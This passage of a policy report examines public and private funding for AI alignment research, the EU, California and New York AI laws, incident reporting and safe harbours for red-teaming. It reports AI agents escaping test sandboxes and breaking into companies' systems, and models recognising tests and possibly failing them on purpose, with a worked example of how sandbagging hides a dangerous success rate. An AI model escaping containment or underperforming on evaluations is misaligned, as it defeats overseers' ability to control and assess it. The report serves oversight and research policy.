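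At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training uses an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. People often picture this as a ball rolling through a landscape where height represents error. With friction, the ball eventually settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Two equally deep valleys may correspond to models with the same test scores, one of which behaves badly in new situations.

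Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. The project will test the method at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training towards well-behaved models. Even if it works, researchers will still have to find which valleys contain those models, which is much of what makes alignment hard.

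Both projects are unlikely to succeed, but a fund with 60 projects can tolerate many failures, provided that the projects don't all depend on the same assumption. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly argues that developers have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working.

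### The missing second round

When ministers announced the first grants, they promised a second round that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still said the round was coming. By August, the institute's main page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The page promised further academic grants but did not name a replacement programme or explain the change.

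One likely reason is that the people who ran the fund had left. In June 2026 AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, launched a non-profit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment non-profit. More of the team were due to join them. The alignment team had run the whole fund, which would be hard to continue without its members because every shortlisted applicant gets an expert adviser.

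The other reason may be money, since the first round used the entire £27 million and a second would have needed new contributions. The AI Security Institute still works on alignment, and in October it was advertising for someone to lead part of that work.

The fund attracted hundreds of applicants, many from outside the field, and stopping after one round wastes some of that interest. Universities plan hiring a year or more ahead, so a department that had counted on a summer call would now have to find other funding or drop the hire. A smaller fund that opened on the same date every year might draw more people into alignment research than a large one with an unpredictable schedule.

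### Small grants, directed programmes and peer review

Other public funders have organised their support quite differently.

| Programme | How it allocates support | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | Small grants through an open call | About £4 million for 20 projects | Closed to applications |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Open call with expert mentoring | Over £27 million for about 60 projects | No similar round expected in 2026 |
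| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | A programme director chooses a goal and teams to pursue it | £59 million | Accepting cybersecurity proposals in September 2026 |
| US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Panels of scientists judge researchers' own proposals | $20 million planned | The call's last deadline was in January 2024 |
| US National AI Research Resource | Researchers apply for computing, data and models | Up to $35 million to run a permanent version | Pilot began in January 2024 |
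| California's CalCompute | Planned public computing cluster | Depends on the state budget | Design report due by January 2027 |

The Systemic Safety Grants, the first scheme from the AI Security Institute (AISI), cover what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets and power grids, so only some of the work counts as technical safety research. A later scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on misuse, safeguards and similar problems. AISI's *Grants* says that proposals should offer research that would not otherwise occur, but a funder can't easily check an applicant's promise of this. Small grants are a cheap way to find out whether an idea or a new researcher is promising, but they are too small to keep a specialised team together for several years.

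The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, took almost the opposite approach with Safeguarded AI, which began with a specific plan. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system acts, along with a precise statement of what counts as safe there. An AI system would then have to supply a proof that its actions met that standard, and a much simpler program would check the proof. People could then trust the result without understanding the AI that produced it. This is a more ambitious version of what the Orange Book called for in computer security.

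ARIA divided the plan among teams with different skills. *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen groups working on the underlying mathematics alone, including some in Oxford and Tallinn. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine learning, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

ARIA cancelled this part of the programme before the end of that year. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency moved the £18 million to the software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA also thought countries had become less likely to agree soon on using such a system as a gatekeeper for AI. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) has two tracks, including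 one for red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

ARIA had sensible reasons for the change, and few public funders could have moved £18 million so quickly. But it had paid several teams to prepare full proposals for a grant that it then withdrew, and other groups may hesitate to bid for the next one. Under the new direction, the £59 million also overstates ARIA's spending on technical safety research, because using AI to verify a power station's software makes the station safer but doesn't necessarily make the AI more trustworthy.

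The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university science outside medicine, left more of the choice to researchers. It launched its safe-learning programme in 2023 with help from Open Philanthropy and announced the first $10.9 million in awards that autumn. Applicants had to produce evidence that a system would stay within defined safety limits, not just that it performed well on average.

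Peer review protects researchers from a single official's preferences, but it tends to be slow, and reviewers from established fields may mark down work that doesn't resemble their own. Experts disagree about which approaches to alignment could work, so there is a good case for using several funding designs at once.

### Public computing

Some governments give researchers access to computers as well as money. A task force appointed by the US government recommended a National AI Research Resource in January 2023 and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later, using machines and computing credits from government agencies and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first themes.

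By August 2025 the pilot had supported over 400 research teams, and NSF was offering up to $35 million over five years to an organisation that would run a permanent version. That is at most $7 million a year for coordination and user support, which would not buy many AI chips, so the resource will continue to depend on what its partners contribute.

California's plans are at an earlier stage, and researchers cannot yet run experiments on CalCompute, its proposed public cloud for research. The September 2025 law that imposed safety duties on frontier developers also created a group to design CalCompute. That provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and the group's report is due by 1 January 2027.

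Britain already has a suitable machine in Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 high-end AI chips. Together, the chips could supply the 27,800 chip-hours in the earlier example in about five hours. If the government reserved 1% of the machine for outside safety researchers, they would get roughly 477,000 chip-hours a year, enough for 17 of those £83,000 allocations. Without a reserved share, safety researchers compete for time with people designing drugs and forecasting the weather, whose projects may look more useful to a general panel.

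Public computing does little to give outside researchers access to closed models. Computing grants are most useful for experiments on open-weight models, and credits for commercial models help only with research that needs just the models' outputs. A government that wants outsiders to study the newest systems would have to combine its computing grants with an agreement on access.

### Resolution and the scale of private money

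Private money could quickly overtake these programmes, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* showed in July 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, promised the new non-profit $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

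At February's exchange rate, the full grant is worth about £119 million, over four times the Alignment Project's total funding. The guaranteed part is three times that funding. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

Irving is a cofounder and the chief scientist of Resolution, according to a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He previously worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI models heavily to search for proofs and run experiments. Its founders argue that developers' safety teams have concentrated on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that closer contact between several kinds of theory would speed up progress.

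The grant and public funding serve different purposes, although public funding looks slow and small by comparison. Coefficient made one large commitment to a known group of people without having to run an open competition. A public fund has to treat strangers fairly, which takes longer but occasionally finds someone a philanthropist would have missed. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It also acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere, as AISI had already discovered. It will grant a little of its money to other groups.

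Philanthropy can't replace a public budget, because a private donor can change its priorities at any time, and Resolution has only one funder so far. But outside alignment research may now continue even without government funding. Governments could add more by funding what donors tend to neglect, such as training new researchers, repeating important experiments and maintaining shared computing.

Comparisons with developers are much harder, because the leading companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment, but it gave no figure for that spending when it announced its contribution to the British fund. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. A fixed percentage is hard to verify when outsiders know neither the total nor what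 the company counts as safety work.

Some developers also make grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service to people studying the safety of open-weight models. The credits are convenient for running a specific experiment, but they can't pay salaries.

### Britain's allocations in October 2026

Before the autumn Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out £415 million for what it called AI security. Less than a third of that money went to the institute that does technical safety research.

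| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend computer systems |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |

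The last two rows make up the £130 million for cyber defence that Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. This money should help protect the country from people who attack it with AI, but it won't help anyone find out whether a model deceives its users. Nor will most of the biosecurity money, which includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to spot dangerous organisms.

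The £120 million is a large increase for AISI, whose budget is roughly £60 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. If spread over three years, it would raise that budget by two-thirds. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and standards, and set no amount aside for outside researchers. AISI could revive the Alignment Project with less than a quarter of the money, but it will have to weigh that against funding the hacking tests that ministers now follow closely.

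As part of this package, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the government's £100 million. Credits are worth less than they appear, because companies value them at the price they charge customers, though supplying them may cost far less. The credits also give the laboratory a strong reason to build its systems around those two companies' models.

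### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon (through AWS) also contribute, so four companies that develop or sell frontier models are supporting research that might show their products to be unsafe.

A company could influence such a fund without rejecting a project. Officials might avoid topics that would embarrass a donor, and researchers might soften their conclusions in the hope of another grant or a job. Medical research offers some evidence that funding affects conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Grant-funded alignment research usually doesn't test a sponsor's product as directly as a drug trial does, so the effect may be smaller.

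AISI has its own conflict of interest, because it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. If it also relies on them to fund its largest grant programme, it has another reason to avoid disputes with them.

The fund's rules provide some protection. AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. The research sponsors, who might have become attached to the proposals they had helped write, did not sit on the final panel. A selection board then made the funding decisions. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the process and only let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review. At £450,000 per project, the grant would pay for about 12.

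These are reasonable safeguards against a company picking its favourites, but they have gaps. AISI told applicants that certain funders might apply their own additional scoring. It also left publication restrictions to be decided case by case, depending on the funder, and said that projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits. Researchers need to know before they start that a funder can't delay a paper reporting a serious flaw in its model.

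Some members of the advisory board, which guides the fund's direction, may also have conflicts of interest. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is on the advisory board too, and his own non-profit received one of the grants. It would be hard to find good advisers without such connections in a small field, and nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But AISI could easily have explained in its announcement how it had handled Bengio's case, and it did not.

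Refusing company money would have meant fewer projects, and developers may be more willing to use research they help fund. Philanthropic money can also be tied to AI companies. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside those companies partly so that they could speak out if they found that alignment was failing, yet they expect much of the next wave of donations to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's IPO.

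AISI could address most of the concern by pooling the companies' contributions, so that no grant depends on a particular donor, and by publishing how much each company gives. It could also guarantee every grantee the right to publish, except for details that would help an attacker. An official with no stake in the companies should decide when that exception applies.

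## What do AI laws require that safety researchers can use?

Legal duties on AI developers can help safety researchers in several ways. A developer that has to test for a danger needs a method, so it may pay for one or hire someone to invent it. A duty to publish gives outsiders facts they can check, and a duty to report accidents builds a record of failures, which researchers lack. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that should help in some of these ways.

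### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that figure in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds

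or about 29 days. Every leading developer trains models on that scale.

Under Article 55 of the act, these developers must evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including attacks meant to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign.

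Developers that follow that chapter set risk thresholds in advance and test each model against them. They cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Their tests should predict what happens outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce the results. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability and guard against deliberate underperformance. Researchers haven't solved several of these problems, so developers that follow the code in effect have to keep up with new research.

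The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Governments can make the second exception harder to use by training and funding more evaluators.

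The EU's rules give researchers limited information. Developers send their detailed reports on each model to the AI Office, and under the code, they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but these summaries are too general to show whether the data included a particular test question.

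### When the Commission can test a model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check a developer's compliance when the documents the office has received are insufficient. The office has no general right to use models for research.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code, and the ability to alter its internal state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record their tests, because a developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them.

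These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They allow at least as much access as the highest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Those researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the AI Office's first evaluation using them would be experimental.

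The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but the Commission may have to choose between the most experienced testers and the most independent ones, because organisations such as METR and Apollo Research gained their experience by working with developers.

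Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can prompt an evaluation of a model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which lets the AI Office request documents, test the model or require changes. A third of the members can authorise a request for information. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

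*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before its powers began. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and still finds it hard to keep up. The AI Office will probably have to choose a few models to evaluate and rely on developers' own tests for the rest.

### The EU's first months of enforcement

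The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

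In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the act, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The FDA gained a similar power over untested drugs in 1962.

So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

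The Commission's tone hardened in September, after several developers' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, telling reporters that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

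Whether the act covers these incidents is disputed. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the test incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts raised the same question after Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

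The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was written for planned trials, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory test is not clearly taking part in one. The Hugging Face case is easier for the Commission because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale that month. If an agent built only on an unreleased model did the same thing, the AI Office would have a weaker claim. This is a serious gap because researchers most need information about the models that developers still use only internally.

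### California and New York

California's SB 53, which also set up the group designing CalCompute, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

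With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they have to explain the type of information removed and keep the full version for five years. The act also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the documents more useful as evidence than a voluntary blog post.

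New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report every year.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
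|---|---|---|---|
| Models or developers covered by the main duties | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety information for the public | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model |
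| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the state laws depend largely on developers' concern for their reputations. The laws would give a company little financial reason to develop an expensive new test.

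The federal government may replace both laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by order. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would override them permanently or nearly so, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

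Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, though the new Congress could agree on a federal standard. For researchers, such a standard would be an improvement if it kept the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents and came with better-funded officials.

### Records of what went wrong

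In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

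act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That is weaker than the promise behind NASA's scheme for pilots, since the AI Office can still use its powers against a developer that reports.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act required this but may not require it for future incidents. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts may be true if the notice went to one office and nobody passed it on.

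The American laws fit such cases badly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

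OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and stole the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena think this was arguably deceptive, but the agents may just have used every available means without trying to hide anything. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably also meets the condition that the test wasn't designed to elicit the behavior. The hardest condition to establish is that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Developers often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated, but the incident report is supposed to start the investigation.

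Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report of any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security. This rule is better for research because the most informative failures are often near misses, like the one at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

The reports would also need more detail. The state laws require little more than a date and a short description. To learn from the Hugging Face case, a researcher would want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off, and how long the company took to notice. They would also want the number of similar runs that went as planned, because five escapes in 1,000 runs and five in a million are very different problems, but a list of incidents would look the same in both cases. AISI's report on its own accident included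 this figure (10 of 122 runs), which makes it more useful than anything the state laws require.

Few researchers will see the mandatory reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of what officials learn about companies' internal use of models. So far, outsiders have learned more from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident publicly, and METR published an investigation of it in August.

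Employees are another source of information about failures. Under SB 53, staff who work on the risk of critical incidents can tell the authorities about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and frontier developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection from punishment doesn't cover staff on other teams who happen to see a bad result, or anyone who goes straight to a journalist.

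The AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers can tell a regulator which documents to ask for, and they make it riskier for a company to leave a bad result out of its published report. They are unlikely to give researchers data directly.

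### Showing that a dangerous ability is absent

The EU's code requires a developer to show that the risk from its model is acceptable. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, though none of these laws literally requires proof of that. This argument alone takes a good deal of research. The table follows a developer trying to show that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus.

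| What the developer needs to show | Research this calls for | Where existing methods run out |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of help would matter | Studies of what stops novices today | Experts disagree about which steps are hardest, and real cases are rare |
| That the test represents those steps | Trials comparing people with and without a model | Trials take months, and realistic ones may be too dangerous to run |
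| That testers brought out the model's full ability | Better tools, instructions and fine-tuning | Nobody can prove that a better technique doesn't exist |
| That the model wasn't underperforming on purpose | Detection of sandbagging, including by examining activations | No detection method is reliable on the newest models |
| That the result will remain true after release | Forecasts of how much new tools will add | Past gains are a poor guide to sudden ones |

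A model that fails all of 100 independent attempts at a test probably has a true success rate below 3% on that test, by the same calculation as in the search for a rare fault. If it fails all of 300 attempts, the limit falls to 1%. But these limits apply only to the model as the testers used it. If another team's software triples the success rate, the developer's 3% limit could become 9%.

A low test score cannot show that a model is below a developer's limit if the model may be failing on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of AISI's disguised tests. Suppose a model could complete a task in 30% of attempts, but recognised 85% of tests and deliberately failed them. It would succeed in only 30% of the remaining 15%, so the testers would record a success rate of 4.5%. A developer with a limit of 10% would then release a model whose real success rate was three times that. AISI did not find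 that Astra was failing on purpose, but a low score no longer rules this out.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would reduce such false negatives, as well as false positives from badly designed tests. Under the code, developers should consider sandbagging, so there is demand for the work of researchers who can detect it.

At some point the model passes the test, and the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. This has already happened with some kinds of hacking. After the Zero Energy tests, nobody could reasonably claim that GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't move through a fairly secure network. The developer then has to show either that its safeguards stop people from misusing the ability or that the model won't misuse it on its own.

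Both arguments are harder to make. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a developer can say how much time and skill an attack takes but not that attacks will fail. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how the model itself will behave in untested situations. The legal duties are therefore most demanding where the science needed to meet them is least developed, which is a good reason to fund it.

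### Does compliance take researchers away from research?

Few people can do this work, and writing reports takes up their time. If a developer releases six models a year and ten researchers spend four weeks on the reports for each, that takes 240 working weeks, or about five full-time researchers. A company with 200 safety researchers could absorb this easily, but one with 15 would lose a third of its team. The American laws exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. The EU decides who has the heaviest duties mainly by the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a poorer guide than company size to how many staff a developer can spare.

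Legal duties can also keep weak tests in use. Once a regulator accepts a set of tests, a developer has good reason not to change it, because a new test might produce a worse result and will raise questions.

The EU ties the duty to the state of the art instead of a named test, so a test that was adequate in 2025 may stop being adequate when researchers show that models recognise it. The code also lets developers use a different method if they can show that it works at least as well. This is an improvement on the Orange Book, which had no such allowance.

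A flexible duty leaves open who decides what the state of the art is. If the leading developers do, they have a reason to advance it slowly, because a company that publishes a better but more expensive test may then have to use it on every model. Its rivals would have to use it too, which reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Academics and government institutes have no such reason. A flexible duty therefore works best when someone other than the developers funds research on tests, and the AI Office needs enough specialists to notice when the science has advanced.

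SB 53 leaves more to the developer, which writes its own framework and must then follow it. Arnold and Llerena warn of a related danger in reporting rules, where a company that must report only when it carries out a risk assessment can reduce its burden by assessing less if the law sets no minimum. They favour regular reports on internal models. METR and other evaluators have argued that a regular schedule would also reduce the rush to finish tests before a launch.

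The first frameworks published under SB 53 suggest that the law has so far changed the legal status of developers' promises more than the developers' methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published voluntary frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Since January 2026, a developer that breaks such a promise could also be breaking the law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The group could make such a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its commitment in detail. Companies might respond to such disputes by writing vaguer frameworks, and California's law does little to prevent that. Legislators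 could discourage this by requiring every framework to include numerical thresholds, the tests used to measure them and the known weaknesses of those tests. Listing the weaknesses would also show outside researchers which problems to work on next.

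## What rights do researchers have to study a model without the developer's permission?

The new AI laws give outsiders more documents to read, but researchers who want to test a developer's claims by experiment usually have to work as ordinary customers. Suppose a university team wants to know how often a commercial chatbot gives dangerous answers about poisons. Without telling the developer about the study, the team buys an account and plans to send 30,000 prompts, many of them jailbreaks.

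### What could happen to the university team

When the team opened its account, it accepted terms of service that probably forbid jailbreaks. If they do, jailbreaking the model is a breach of contract, and the developer could sue. But the developer would struggle to show that it lost much money from prompts the team had paid for, so a contract lawsuit is probably not the team's biggest worry.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the act when he used his own login to look up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A research team that breaks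 a developer's terms of service while using a valid account is in a similar position, but the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of someone's access.

Researchers face more legal risk if the developer bans them and they return under another name. In 2016, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A developer could argue that a ban has the same legal effect as Facebook's demand. To sue, the developer would normally need to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating what happened.

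Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, applies to research on a model only if the model's safeguards count as such a lock. If they do, damages start at $200 for each act of circumvention, so 30,000 jailbreak prompts could in theory cost a research team $6 million.

A developer can end a study without going to court by suspending the researchers' account. If it did so after 2,000 prompts, they would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts. Researchers may never publish a study that ends this way, so the companies least tolerant of testing may be underrepresented in published research.

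The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for this kind of research, cited a jailbreak study in which researchers ran only "a small experiment" on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. They also tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots and reported no trouble.

### The proposal for safe harbours

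A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from punishment if they keep to certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by comparing how seven developers' policies protected outside researchers.

| Developer | Gave users some justification when enforcing its rules | Had an appeals process | Had suspended researchers' accounts, to the authors' knowledge |
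|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Several AI companies promised not to sue people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. The promises generally didn't cover researchers who got a model to produce hate speech or instructions for a weapon. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether the promise would protect them.

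Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. Reid Southen, a film artist, used the generator to produce images that closely resembled scenes from films. The company banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives the terms of service that would forbid the study. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, offers an appeal if it does, and reinstates researchers it has wrongly penalised. The university team would need both, because a promise not to sue is little use to a team that has lost its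 account.

Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor for such research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reported that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until a government required them to.

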